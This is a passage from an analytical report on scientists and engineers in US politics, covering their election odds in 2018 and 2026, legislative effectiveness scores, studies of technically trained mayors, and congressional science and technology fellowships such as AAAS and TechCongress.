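The discrepancy is in the health category, where the breakdown by profession adds up to 193 people (52 physicians, 65 registered nurses, 8 pharmacists, 11 dentists and 57 others) but the breakdown by gender adds up to only 137 (65 men and 72 women). If 137 is right, so is the total of 231, and the number of health professionals fell by about a third in six months. If 193 is right, the overall decline was closer to 8%. Overlap between categories could explain a small difference, but in 2024 the categories summed to 311, only two more than the stated total.

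Both breakdowns have the same counts of scientists and engineers. The combined total fell from 100 to 94, which is about 1.2% of the country's 7,523 state legislators. A loss of six people across fifty states could easily come from ordinary turnover, so it is weak evidence that scientists are giving up on elected office, a possibility the New Jersey State Policy Lab raises.

Six states (Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming) had no identifiable scientist or engineer in their legislatures. New Hampshire had the most legislators with science or health backgrounds (20), but it also has by far the largest legislature, with 424 seats.

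### The candidates of 2018

Head counts of scientists in office don't measure how many tried to get there. After the 2016 presidential election, as many as 7,000 potential candidates contacted 314 Action, according to Science News' *An antiscience political climate is driving scientists to run for office*. Most did not run. Some of the 7,000 were presumably interested in state or local office, so the figure is not a fair denominator for seats in Congress. Still, the odds of winning office are probably much worse for scientists who think about running than for those who become candidates.

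Journalists disagreed widely about how many scientists ran for Congress in 2018. Science News counted about 25 candidates for federal office, excluding physicians, while Daley reported more than 60. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Midterm Elections See Major Influx of Scientists to Office* reported more than two dozen candidates, at least seven of whom won House seats. Those figures imply a success rate of roughly one in four, which is far too high because short lists compiled from the news tend to miss candidates who lost early.

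The most complete list is in *Political Scientists* (Motta, 2020), which found 194 congressional candidates with STEM backgrounds in 2018. Three-quarters were running for Congress for the first time, and most were Democrats and men. Of these candidates, 9% left the race before the primary, 62% lost the primary, 17% won a nomination but lost the general election, and 12% won seats.

The 12% includes 11 sitting members, all of whom won, so excluding them gives more useful odds for an outsider. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

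| Outcome in 2018 | All 194 candidates | The 183 who were not incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the primary | 18 (9%) | 18 (10%) |
| Lost the primary | 120 (62%) | 120 (66%) |
| Lost the general election | 33 (17%) | 33 (18%) |
| Elected | 23 (12%) | 12 (7%) |

Rounding makes little difference. If 12% meant 24 winners instead of 23, the non-incumbents' rate would still be 7%. But there were few winners, so a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

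The primary and the general election were about equally hard. Of roughly 165 non-incumbents who stayed in until the primary, 45 (27%) won it, and 12 of those (also 27%) won in November. A scientist who already has a major-party nomination therefore has much better odds than one who has just announced a campaign.

Zimmer (2018), in *Meet the Scientists Still in the Running for Congressional Seats*, reports that 30 of nearly 50 Democrats whom Science magazine was tracking lost their primaries, or about 60%, which supports the primary figure. Voters may not have been rejecting scientists in particular. In 22 of the races, the candidates faced more than 140 rivals, an average of over six per race. If everyone in a field of seven had an equal chance, each candidate would lose six times in seven.

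Although 27% is nearly twice one-seventh, the difference doesn't show that scientists do better than average. The crowded primaries were mostly in districts that the party thought it could win. Motta's list also includes candidates in hopeless districts, where nominations are easier to get and less likely to lead to a seat.

The 7% also comes from 2018, when Democrats, the party of most of these candidates, gained about 40 House seats. A scientist running in an ordinary year, or as a Republican in 2018, would probably have a lower chance of winning.

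### Endorsements, earlier office and open seats

Motta found that Democrats whom 314 Action endorsed in 2018 were significantly more likely than other candidates to reach the general election, but cautions that the group may have picked people who were already likely to win. Eight of the candidates it endorsed for Congress won, according to Scientific American's *Scientist–Politicians Rack Up Wins on Election Day*.

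The win rate of candidates endorsed by 314 Action reflects a selection effect, probably a large one. A group with limited money has good reason to check fundraising and polls before endorsing anyone, and early victories help it raise more. Its endorsement may still help candidates win, since advertising can make an unknown candidate better known and other donors may follow. Separating the effect of endorsement from that of selection would require comparing endorsed candidates with similar ones who narrowly missed an endorsement, but 314 Action does not publish its shortlist.

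Earlier office is a more dependable advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service, 70% of current House members had held elected office before entering Congress, and 210 had been state or territorial legislators. At least 91 members of the two chambers had worked as congressional staff, six times the number of scientists and engineers. These figures cover only winners, so they do not give a success rate. Gary Jacobson's *Strategic Politicians and the Dynamics of U.S. House Elections, 1946–86* (1989) found that challengers who had held elective office beat incumbents roughly four times as often as those who had not.

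As a rough calculation for scientists, if a fifth of the 183 non-incumbents in 2018 had held office before and won four times as often as the rest, the overall rate of 7% would split into about 4% for the inexperienced and 17% for the experienced. Both assumptions are guesses, and Jacobson's ratio covers general elections against incumbents, not primaries or open seats. But for someone who has never held office, 7% is probably an upper estimate.

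The 2024 results fit this pattern. *314 Action Fund Adds 15 New Races and Expands 2026 Map* (Polyak, 2025) lists seven new members of Congress whom 314 Action Fund helped elect in 2024. Six had already served in state legislatures, and the seventh, George Whitesides, had run the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic. Three of the seven were physicians, so fewer than seven were technical experts.

Experience does not guarantee a nomination. Scientific American's *For Scientists Running for Congress, Victory Doesn't Depend on Science* (2018) describes that year's congressional campaign by Aruna Miller, an engineer and Maryland state legislator. She raised more from outside donors than anyone else in the race and had endorsements from more than two dozen colleagues. She lost the primary to David Trone, a wine retailer who funded most of his campaign himself.

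Miller's seat was open, with no incumbent running. Open seats remove the hardest opponent but attract more candidates. Where one party is dominant, its primary effectively decides the election, so local politicians who have waited years for a vacancy all enter. In a seat held by the other party, the nomination may be easier to win, but the general election is usually much harder unless there is a landslide for the candidate's party.

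Scientists can struggle in a primary for an open seat even when they are well known for work directly relevant to elections. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who had used statistics to fight gerrymandering, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary in New Jersey's 12th district after the Democratic incumbent decided to retire. With about 85% of the vote counted, he was third with 9.7%, behind a local mayor and the winner, Adam Hamawy, who had 27.8% (Planet Princeton's *Adam Hamawy wins Democratic primary in New Jersey’s 12th Congressional District* (2026)).

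Hamawy, a surgeon and army veteran, was himself a political newcomer, but he defeated an assemblywoman and two mayors. WHYY's *Adam Hamawy won a wide-open Democratic primary* (2026) credits much of his success to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. New Jersey had also abandoned its "county line" ballots, which gave the local party's preferred candidates a prominent position. Outside money and a change in ballot design can evidently make up for inexperience, but candidates have little control over either.

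### The 2026 landslide

In November 2026, 14 of the 17 House candidates backed by 314 Action won (82%), according to the Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026). That rate is about twelve times the rate for non-incumbents in 2018, but the two rates measure different things, and most of the gap is probably not due to scientists becoming more popular.

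The 17 were general-election candidates, so the count excludes anyone who lost a primary. Some may have been incumbents, who usually win. The right comparison from 2018 is the 27% win rate among non-incumbent nominees, not the 7% rate among all non-incumbents, though some of those nominees had no backing from 314 Action.

The group had counted many more campaigns a year earlier, when Polyak wrote in December 2025 that it was working with 55 for federal or statewide office. If the 14 House winners, the new senators Abdul El-Sayed and Annie Andrews, and the new governor of Ohio, Amy Acton, all came from those 55, about 31% of the campaigns won. This figure is rough because some winners may have joined later, some of the 55 may never have received an endorsement, and other statewide winners would raise the total. The group says that over its first decade it supported more than 1,500 candidates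 for all levels of office and elected more than 500, or around a third.

Nobody seems to have compiled a list for 2026 like the one Motta made for 2018, so the number of scientists who lost primaries is unknown, though it was probably large. More scientists ran for state and federal office than ever before, and 314 Action received nearly three times its usual number of applications, according to Eos' *Hundreds of Candidates Put the Science in Political Science* (2026). The number of seats did not triple, so even with a landslide, the success rate for everyone who started a campaign could have been lower than in 2018.

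314 Action had also spent $12 million by July, already its highest total for any election cycle (Washington Examiner's *Democrats with science backgrounds see $12 million boost from STEM PAC* (2026)). Giagnorio reports that the total was over $22 million by mid-October, of which $14.5 million went to Democratic primaries. Spending most of the money on primaries makes sense if the aim is to elect more scientists, because the choice in a primary is between a scientist and another Democrat, whereas in a general election the group's money mostly helps a Democrat beat a Republican.

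It concentrated its general-election spending in six competitive districts. Nearly half of the $7.6 million supported Richard Pan, a paediatrician in California. Three of the other candidates, Rutinel, Amish Shah of Arizona and Rebecca Bennett of New Jersey, each received about $0.5 million to $1 million in support and won. Their wins are hard to credit to the money, because Democrats who did not receive it were also winning difficult districts.

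Knurick reports that Democrats had flipped 43 House seats with some races still uncalled. *Colorful Members of the Blue Wave* (MacFarlane, 2026) profiles several of the new members, including a firefighter, a podcaster and a calculus teacher who won a rural Minnesota district that Republicans had considered safe. Lakesha Womack, a minister in North Carolina, raised less than $60,000 in October and beat an incumbent who had raised more than $2 million. When newcomers from so many backgrounds are winning, a scientist's victory is weak evidence that voters wanted a scientist.

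Winning 14 of 17 races is weak evidence that a science background or help from 314 Action gave these candidates an advantage. If Democrats of any profession had a 75% chance in each of those districts that year, they would have won 14 or more of the 17 about a third of the time without either advantage. The 75% is invented for illustration, and a proper test would match each scientist with a Democrat from another profession in a similar district.

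Most of the winners were also in medicine. WNYC's *The Democratic 'STEM' Wave Sends Record Number of Healthcare Professionals and Scientists* describes a record number of doctors, nurses and scientists entering Congress, but not necessarily a record number of engineers or physicists. Doctors had an obvious reason to run, since health policy was a major issue that they could discuss from daily experience. The Bulwark's *Democratic Doctors Are Pouring Into Politics* contrasts them with climate scientists, who did not run in large numbers, and suggests that climate is harder to explain in a campaign and less urgent to voters than their own health. Experts in other technical subjects would probably face the same difficulty.

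A few of the new members have technical backgrounds. *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms* (Haupt, 2026) mentions Daniel Biss, a mathematician in Illinois, and Jasmine Clark, a microbiologist in Georgia. Biss has a doctorate from MIT and taught at the University of Chicago. Clark teaches biology at Emory University and has studied genetic material from people with HIV. *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, adds Bennett, who has a degree in chemical engineering, and the Republican John Cowan, a neurosurgeon who studied physics as an undergraduate.

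*28 newly elected members of congress you should know in global health* (Ratevosian, 2026) gives a provisional count of about 110 first-time members in the incoming class. If Biss, Clark, Bennett and Rutinel count as technical experts, the four make up 3.6% of these new members, close to technical experts' 2.8% share of the current Congress. Reporters may have missed a few engineers with less prominent science careers, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but a few more would not noticeably change the make-up of Congress.

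Three of those four, Biss, Clark and Rutinel, had been state legislators. Biss's path was especially long. He lost his first race for the Illinois House in 2008, won a seat there in 2010, moved to the state Senate, lost a primary for governor in 2018 and later became mayor of Evanston. By the time he won an open seat in Congress, in a safely Democratic district, he had been a politician for longer than he had been a professional mathematician.

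The effect of a landslide is hard to judge without a study like Motta's for an ordinary year. The nearest evidence is from 2020, when Republicans gained House seats. *New Scientist Candidates for U.S. Congress Fared Worse Than Expected in 2020* (2020) describes disappointing results for newcomers. Barbara Bollier, a physician and Kansas state legislator, lost her Senate race, as did Al Gross, an orthopaedic surgeon in Alaska. Bollier's loss suggests that legislative experience and a medical career were not enough to win a Republican state without a strong national swing.

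Incumbents did much better. House members with STEM backgrounds endorsed by 314 Action won 12 of their 14 races in 2020, with one of the other two still too close to call. Several had first won their seats in the 2018 landslide. The scientists elected in 2026 will probably also find re-election easier than their first campaign, but those in normally Republican districts will be at more risk when the national mood changes.

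## Whether members with technical training pass more laws

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether scientists and engineers in Congress do better at passing laws than their colleagues. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in the House become law on their own. Studies of other backgrounds, such as military service or an elite degree, have found advantages of about 20% at most, which are small compared with the advantage of chairing a committee.

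### How the score works

Most of this research uses the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman devised to measure how far members advance the bills they sponsor. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* lists five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment. For each stage it reaches, a commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, earns its sponsor 1 point. An ordinary substantive bill earns 5, and a "substantive and significant" one earns 10.

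For each stage, the center divides the member's points by the whole chamber's points. It then adds the five fractions and multiplies the sum by *N*/5, where *N* is the number of members. This makes the average score exactly 1. It is easier to divide the member's points by the average member's points at each stage and then average the five ratios, which gives the same score.

Suppose a member introduces 23 bills, of which 5 are commemorative, 17 are substantive and 1 is significant. Two of the substantive bills receive action in committee and beyond it. One of those passes the House and becomes law.

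| Stage | Member's points | Average member's points (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Action in committee | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Action beyond committee | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Passed the House | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Became law | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The member's score is 4.5/5, or 0.9. It would have been 0.41 if the successful bill had only named a post office, and 1.51 if the bill had been significant. One bill can change the score this much because few bills become law, so a member's score for a single Congress is partly luck.

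The label "significant" depends on outside attention. Since 2021 a bill has qualified if Congressional Quarterly's magazine mentioned it in at least two stories, or if it appeared in certain lists of key votes and fact sheets. A technical bill that matters a great deal to engineers but attracts little such attention would count as ordinary.

Introductions make up a fifth of the score, so members could also manipulate it by introducing many bills. In March 2023 Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced 521 funding bills in one day, and none went any further. Volden and Wiseman counted them as a single bill. In the invented chamber above, counting them separately would have added almost five points to his score.

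The center also calculates a benchmark, the score it would expect from a member with the same seniority, party status and chair positions. Members who score more than 1.5 times their benchmark exceed expectations, and those who score less than half of it fall short. A score of 0.9 would exceed expectations for a minority-party newcomer with a benchmark of 0.5 but fall short for a subcommittee chair with a benchmark of 2.

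The Center for Effective Lawmaking gives members no credit for amending other members' bills, helping them pass or blocking them, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The center also doesn't judge whether a law is good. These are serious gaps for a study of experts, because a chemist would get full credit for sponsoring an unworkable safety standard that became law but none for persuading colleagues to drop one.

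### Bills that pass inside other bills

The center scores each Congress after it ends, so the latest scores cover 2023 to 2025. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, report that the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills and that the House produced less than one law for every two members. At most, about 2% of House bills became law. Gary Peters of Michigan earned the highest score the center has recorded for a senator, 10.6, yet only 15 of his 152 bills became law.

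The 2% passage rate leaves out bills that pass as part of a larger one. Mary Kroeger and colleagues examined 30 years of laws and found that more bills now become law inside other bills than on their own, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*. Including them would roughly double the rate, to perhaps 4%.

Until 2021 the score did not count this kind of success. Under those rules, the sponsors of the energy foundation bill would have received no credit for its enactment within the CHIPS and Science Act. The center now compares the texts by breaking each into overlapping runs of five words and counting how many runs they share. It also adjusts for length, since a short bill copied whole into a thousand-page law would account for very little of the combined text. If the match is close enough, the sponsor gets credit for the last three stages.

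Counting text enacted inside other bills can make a member's record look very different. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. One passed the House and none became law by itself, but at least 11 became law largely intact inside other bills, and Bacon had the second-highest score among House Republicans. Senator Joni Ernst had no standalone laws either, but got text from four of her bills enacted, including one on artificial intelligence.

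The measure still doesn't count a single sentence added to someone else's bill, or text that staff write directly into a committee draft. Much of an expert's work may take these forms. The old and new scores correlate at about 0.9 in the House, so the new scores probably don't overturn older findings about members in general. They could matter more for a small group that works on unusual subjects, because Kroeger and colleagues found that the practice varies considerably between policy areas.

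### What predicts a high score

Positions of power predict the score far better than anything in a member's biography. The estimates below come from *Elite Education and Legislative Behavior in the U.S. Congress* (Volden, Wai and Wiseman, 2020), which covers scores from 1973 to 2014. Each figure is the change in score associated with one characteristic when the others stay the same.

| Characteristic | House | Senate |
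|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | +3.13 | +1.09 |
| Subcommittee chair | +0.76 | +0.26 |
| Member of the majority party | +0.48 | +0.31 |
| Each additional two-year Congress served | +0.06 | +0.11, shrinking over time |
| Former member of a highly professional state legislature | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Former member of a part-time state legislature | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Degree from an elite institution | +0.12 | −0.02 |

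The figures for state legislators depend on an index that compares each legislature's pay, staff and session length with those of Congress. The table uses 0.6, roughly California's level, for a highly professional legislature and 0.1 for a part-time one. These estimates are less certain than those for chairs and party status, but they support the claim in the Batten School's *How Effective Is Your Member of Congress?* that state experience helps only if it was in a professional, full-time legislature.

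A House member would need about eight terms of seniority to match the benefit of being in the majority. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, minority members usually can't get their bills through committee, but the bills that do reach the full House pass more often than the majority's.

Committee chairs score higher partly because the job gives them certain bills to sponsor. Sam Graves had the highest score in the House in the 118th Congress while chairing its transportation committee, and his laws included the periodic renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Tom Cole, another chair, sponsored stopgap funding bills. Congress would almost certainly have passed some version of these bills under any chair, so the scores overstate what the two men changed personally.

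Committee chairs' advantage has also shrunk. Chairs in the 118th House averaged a score of 2.47, compared with 1.44 for the majority party as a whole and 0.55 for the minority. They averaged only 1.05 standalone laws each, the lowest figure in data going back to 1973. Volden and Wiseman attribute the decline to party leaders, who have taken power from committees since the mid-1990s. This is bad for experts, because committees give members the most reason to specialise.

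### Education, military service and earlier jobs

Elite education initially appeared to give House members a modest advantage, worth about two terms of seniority. A later version of the study, *On the Decline of Elite-Educated Republicans in Congress* by Volden, Wai and Wiseman, covers 1973 to 2023 and splits members by party and chamber. House Democrats with elite degrees scored about 17% higher than other House Democrats, but there was no significant difference among House Republicans or senators of either party. Because the effect appeared in only one of four groups, it is weaker evidence than if the researchers had predicted it for House Democrats alone.

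Volden and colleagues' elite category puts MIT engineers together with Harvard lawyers, so it doesn't isolate technical training. They also don't claim that the education caused the higher scores. The ambition and ability that get someone into Stanford may also help them pass bills later. In the 2020 paper, elite-educated House members introduced 0.84 significant bills per Congress, against 0.69 for other members, so their higher scores may simply reflect more attempts.

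The result for military service is slightly larger. Joseph Amoroso studied House members from 1995 to 2021 and found that those who had served on active duty were about 20% more effective than non-veterans (Dolan 2025, *Veteran lawmakers are more effective and bipartisan*). The difference was about half the advantage of being in the majority party and remained after he accounted for seniority and committee positions. He could not tell whether service made people better legislators or whether people suited to teamwork were more likely to enlist.

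Working-class jobs seem to affect the positions members take more than how many laws they pass. In *White-Collar Government* (2013), Nicholas Carnes found that members who had held such jobs took more pro-worker positions on economic policy. In *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), he and Noam Lupu found that politicians with college degrees were not more productive legislators than those without.

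Eric Hansen and Sarah Treul studied all fifty state legislatures and found that lawyers were the only occupational group that seemed more effective than their colleagues. The study concentrated on people who had worked in law, government or politics, so its findings may not apply to engineers. But it suggests that knowing statutes and procedure may help members pass bills more than knowing the subject of the bills.

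### What is known about scientists and engineers

Subject knowledge may help members pass laws. The Batten School, summarising Volden and Wiseman's research, recommends that members build an agenda around their background and policy expertise. Paschall (2018), in *Legislative Commitment in Congress*, studied the bills that members sponsored from 1989 to 2008 and linked intense, specialised and consistent agendas to later legislative success. But members can specialise without a degree in the subject. One of Paschall's examples is Lane Evans, who became known for work on veterans' issues, including compensation for exposure to Agent Orange.

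The most direct test of technical training comes from Britain, though it measures bills proposed rather than laws passed. Myers and Coffé's *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM* examined private members' bills, which MPs introduce without government sponsorship, from the 2015 to 2017 Parliament. MPs with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on those subjects. But MPs with both a technical degree and a technical career devoted about 35% of their proposals to those subjects, compared with 25% for MPs with neither.

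That difference appeared among MPs who co-sponsored bills but not among those who presented them. Myers and Coffé suggest that MPs without technical training may recruit scientists as co-sponsors to make a bill look more authoritative. If so, some of the difference arises because colleagues wanted the scientists' credentials, not because of the scientists' own priorities.

The results also differed by sex. Women with technical degrees had a 72% chance of proposing at least one technical bill, compared with 30% for men with such degrees. Among men, a technical degree was associated with fewer such proposals. Part of this pattern may be explained by health, since 38 of the 58 technical bills concerned the life sciences, mostly healthcare, and women MPs were more likely to have worked in that area. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a computer scientist would behave as an MP.

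Evidence from British MPs' votes is weaker still. An analysis of votes on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill, described in an LSE article, found no strong evidence that scientifically trained MPs were more likely to vote on scientific issues. Interviews with a small group of former MPs suggested that their interest in science didn't necessarily come from their education or earlier work.

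This would be hard to test properly in the US Congress because only 15 members are engineers or natural scientists. If scores had a standard deviation of 1, which is probably generous, the gap between their average and everyone else's would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 in any one Congress. The test could miss an advantage as large as that of being in the House majority. Combining several decades of data would help less than expected because the same few people would appear repeatedly.

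Individual scores can show what is possible but not what is typical. The four members below appear in Volden and Wiseman's lists of high performers. The center's definition of exceeding expectations implies a maximum value for each member's benchmark.

| Member | Background | Score, 2023–2025 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Alex Padilla (D) | Mechanical engineering degree; briefly wrote aerospace software | 2.88 | Below 1.92 |
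| Sen. Jacky Rosen (D) | Computer programmer | 1.57 | Below 1.04 |
| Rep. Buddy Carter (R) | Pharmacist | 3.63 | Below 2.42 |
| Rep. Jennifer Kiggans (R) | Nurse practitioner and navy pilot | 2.30 | Below 1.53 |

The table has a strong selection effect because it draws on lists of high performers, which leave out technically trained members with ordinary scores. Of the 40 members ranked in the top ten for their party and chamber, only Padilla and Rosen were technical experts. That is 5%, which is not clearly different from technical experts' share of Congress. Both also chaired subcommittees, and Padilla had spent far longer in politics than in engineering.

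Technical members don't dominate technical subjects either. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) lists the top scorer from each party and chamber in each policy area. Of the eight leaders in energy and technology, only Steve Daines, a Montana Republican with a chemical engineering degree, had trained as a scientist or engineer. Several of the others chaired committees, including Maria Cantwell, a former software executive.

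### Effective state legislators are more likely to run

Many scientists reach Congress through a state legislature. Their record there is some guide to their chances of reaching Congress, mainly because it predicts whether they will run. In a study published in the American Political Science Review, Danielle Thomsen, Sarah Treul, Volden and Wiseman followed state legislators from 1993 to 2018 and compared each one's effectiveness with that of colleagues in similar positions. Dolan (2026) summarises the results in *Good lawmakers go to Congress because they choose to run*.

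When a safe seat for their party opened up, highly effective state legislators had a 5.3% chance of reaching the House, compared with 4.9% for average legislators and 2.8% for ineffective ones. The main difference was between ineffective legislators and everyone else.

Most of the difference came from who chose to run. About 13.2% of the highly effective legislators entered the race, compared with 8% of the ineffective ones. Dividing the chance of election by the chance of running gives success rates of roughly 40% and 35%. The study found no relationship between effectiveness and winning primaries or general elections. Voters may not know who is effective, since campaigns and local news seldom mention it.

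A strong record of passing bills therefore does little by itself to help a scientist in a state legislature win elections. It may still help indirectly if party leaders notice it and encourage the scientist to run. The type of legislature also matters. In professional legislatures, only about 0.2% of highly effective members ran for Congress when no seat was open, perhaps because they already had influence and did not want to risk losing it.

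Selection into Congress also complicates comparisons of members by profession. If scientists who are bad at legislating tend to stay in state legislatures, those who reach Congress will look better than a typical scientist would. The same is true of lawyers and teachers, though, so selection would give scientists a false advantage only if it were stricter for them.

### Technically trained mayors

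Researchers have better evidence on mayors, because there are thousands of them and some win by very few votes. A close-election study compares cities where one kind of candidate barely won with cities where that kind barely lost. If luck decided these races, the two groups of cities should otherwise be similar, so later differences can reasonably be attributed to who won.

*When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) applied this method to Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic. It identified 98 municipalities where a candidate with a technical degree and technical work experience came first or second in the 2016 mayoral election. Municipalities that narrowly elected such a candidate had fewer Covid-19 deaths and hospitalisations between March and November 2020. These mayors made more use of measures such as compulsory masks, which seemed to explain part of the difference.

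The finding is plausible but fragile, because only the closest races count towards the estimate and the effective sample is therefore smaller than 98. Dos Passos and Cubillos also found educational records for only 188 of 401 candidates and used a machine-learning model to guess which of the rest had technical degrees. They note that earlier studies found no robust effect of politicians' scientific backgrounds on public-sector reform or on votes on scientific issues. Other researchers used close elections to study Brazilian mayors who had worked in health services and found no significant reduction in mortality over a 15-year period.

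Studies of general education also show mixed results. *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics* found that highly educated Brazilian mayors allocated public money differently from other mayors. *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (2025) found that college-educated mayors in Italy reduced excess deaths during the first wave of Covid-19 but not the second. This may be because a mayor's own judgment mattered most early on, before there were established rules to follow.

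A mayor can order masks without anyone else's approval, as with the tax reminder letters, but a legislator needs a majority. A House member has one vote in 435, so training changes the outcome only if it also changes what other members do. Scientific training could therefore make a large difference in a mayor's office and almost none in a legislature.

Close elections to Congress could provide a more relevant test, but too few of them involve technical candidates. About 45 non-incumbent technical candidates reached the general election in 2018, and only the closest of those races would count. Researchers would need nearly 400 narrow winners and as many narrow losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference in scores with a standard deviation of 1.

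## What science and technology fellows do, and where they go afterwards

A fellowship lets a scientist work in a legislature without being elected, usually for a year, and someone other than the legislature usually pays. About 27% of the technologists TechCongress has placed in Congress later took jobs as congressional staff. Fellowships seem to draw people into government careers they would not otherwise have had. The evidence that fellows change laws is much weaker, and most of it comes from the fellows and their sponsors.

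### How a fellowship works

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs the oldest programme, works with about 30 professional societies, many of which fund their own fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with expertise in AI and biotechnology, pays its fellows directly. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base salaries of $130,000 for people with a doctorate or at least three years' experience, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows. In 2023, most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, warned that paying too much would attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards.

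A few fellows are paid with public money instead. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is hiring an AI fellow to join his own staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* (Irwin, 2026), he appears to be the first House member to recruit someone to work only on AI.

Fellows and offices choose each other. The American Physical Society's congressional fellows take a two-week orientation course, interview on Capitol Hill and then pick an office (Johnson, 2023, *As the Congressional Science Fellowship Turns 50, Former Fellows Reflect*). Horizon provides a longer, part-time course and helps with introductions and interview preparation. It reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and most get several offers. But these fellows have already got through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid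 work test.

A fellow has no vote, cannot introduce a bill, and works under the host's direction. An ethics rule also bars House offices from giving fellows work that benefits their sponsor. TechCongress says in an advertisement on the job board Diversify Tech that its own independence rules are much stricter than Congress requires. Some hosts set further limits, such as keeping fellows away from politically charged subjects.

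### What fellows do all day

Fellows rarely spend the year on the subject they studied. Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* (2006) describes Jonna Hamilton, who did her doctorate on how puffins use their wings and then handled energy and environment issues for Senator Richard Durbin. Eleanore Edson, a neurobiologist in Hillary Clinton's office, met constituents, sought support for pending bills and worked on ideas for new ones. Donald Engel, who had studied proteins, worked on mathematics and science education for Rush Holt, a member of Congress who was also a physicist and former fellow. Engel said he had to become an expert immediately on whatever came up.

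The best account of how fellows divide their effort is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation of TechCongress. Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of the staff who supervised them, and asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy.

| Tool | Fellows who named it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters from members to agencies or companies | 7 |
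| Preparing for hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

TechCongress includes writing legislation among a fellow's duties in *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*, but only two of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed mentioned bills. That count probably understates how many would mention them over a full year, since half were still serving and Shorr had timed their interviews for their third month. Even so, letters are quicker to learn to write than bills and don't need a majority. One fellow valued letters because they shame recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about something should legislate.

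Supervisors particularly valued having fellows in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where a technologist could tell the office whether a claim about a product was plausible. One fellow found in the first month that an agency had not made legally required updates to its privacy protections. Another called offices that were pursuing technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to drop the proposals.

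Fellows were sometimes useful for reasons other than their technical knowledge. One fellow, among those with the most policy experience, credited success to being an activist and said engineers know far more than an office can use. A supervisor said fellows often lack a sense of whether a proposal will get attention or matter to voters at home. But most learned fast, and both fellows and supervisors described people taking on substantial responsibilities within two months.

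### AAAS

AAAS started its programme in 1973 with seven fellows, all in congressional offices. According to AAAS's *Program History*, the 2024–25 class had 281 fellows, spread across the federal government. AAAS puts its total number of alumni at both "nearly 4,000" and 4,645, and in neither figure does it separate fellows who served in Congress from those who served in executive agencies.

A rough estimate is that a little under 1,000 fellows have served in Congress, about a fifth of the larger total. This assumes that the congressional class grew steadily from seven people to about 30, or one for each partner society. The estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred, because some societies sponsor more than one fellow and growth may not have been steady.

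Physics Today gives an old rule of thumb that roughly a third of congressional fellows stay in policy, a third return to academia and a third do something else. It gives no source for the rule, and "policy" is much broader than Congress. Of the four fellows the magazine describes who had just finished, three had found policy work in the Washington area, two at a research institute and one at the Forest Service. None had stayed on a congressional staff. Johnson's three former fellows, whom she presumably chose because their careers had gone well, were at the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and a consultancy.

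These are too few people to calculate a retention rate, but they suggest that well under a third of AAAS fellows stay in Congress.

### TechCongress

Travis Moore, a former legislative director for a House member, founded TechCongress. It placed two fellows in its first class, five in the next and six in 2018. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023) mentions hundreds of applicants for the first few classes, so probably fewer than one in ten got in.

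Moore expected fellows to return to industry after a year. He later decided they were far more useful if they stayed, and TechCongress began to treat the fellowship as a route to a permanent job. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (December 2025) counts 130 fellows placed, of whom 35 became full-time congressional staff, or 27% (95% confidence interval about 20% to 35%). The rate has apparently been fairly stable, since by mid-2018 two of the seven fellows who had finished were on the staff of their host offices.

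The counts differ slightly. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) reports that TechCongress had placed nearly 140 people, including 15 in January 2026, which implies fewer than 130 before then. Another TechCongress post, *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, lists 30 hires out of 123 fellows. Dividing 35 by 123 gives 28%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

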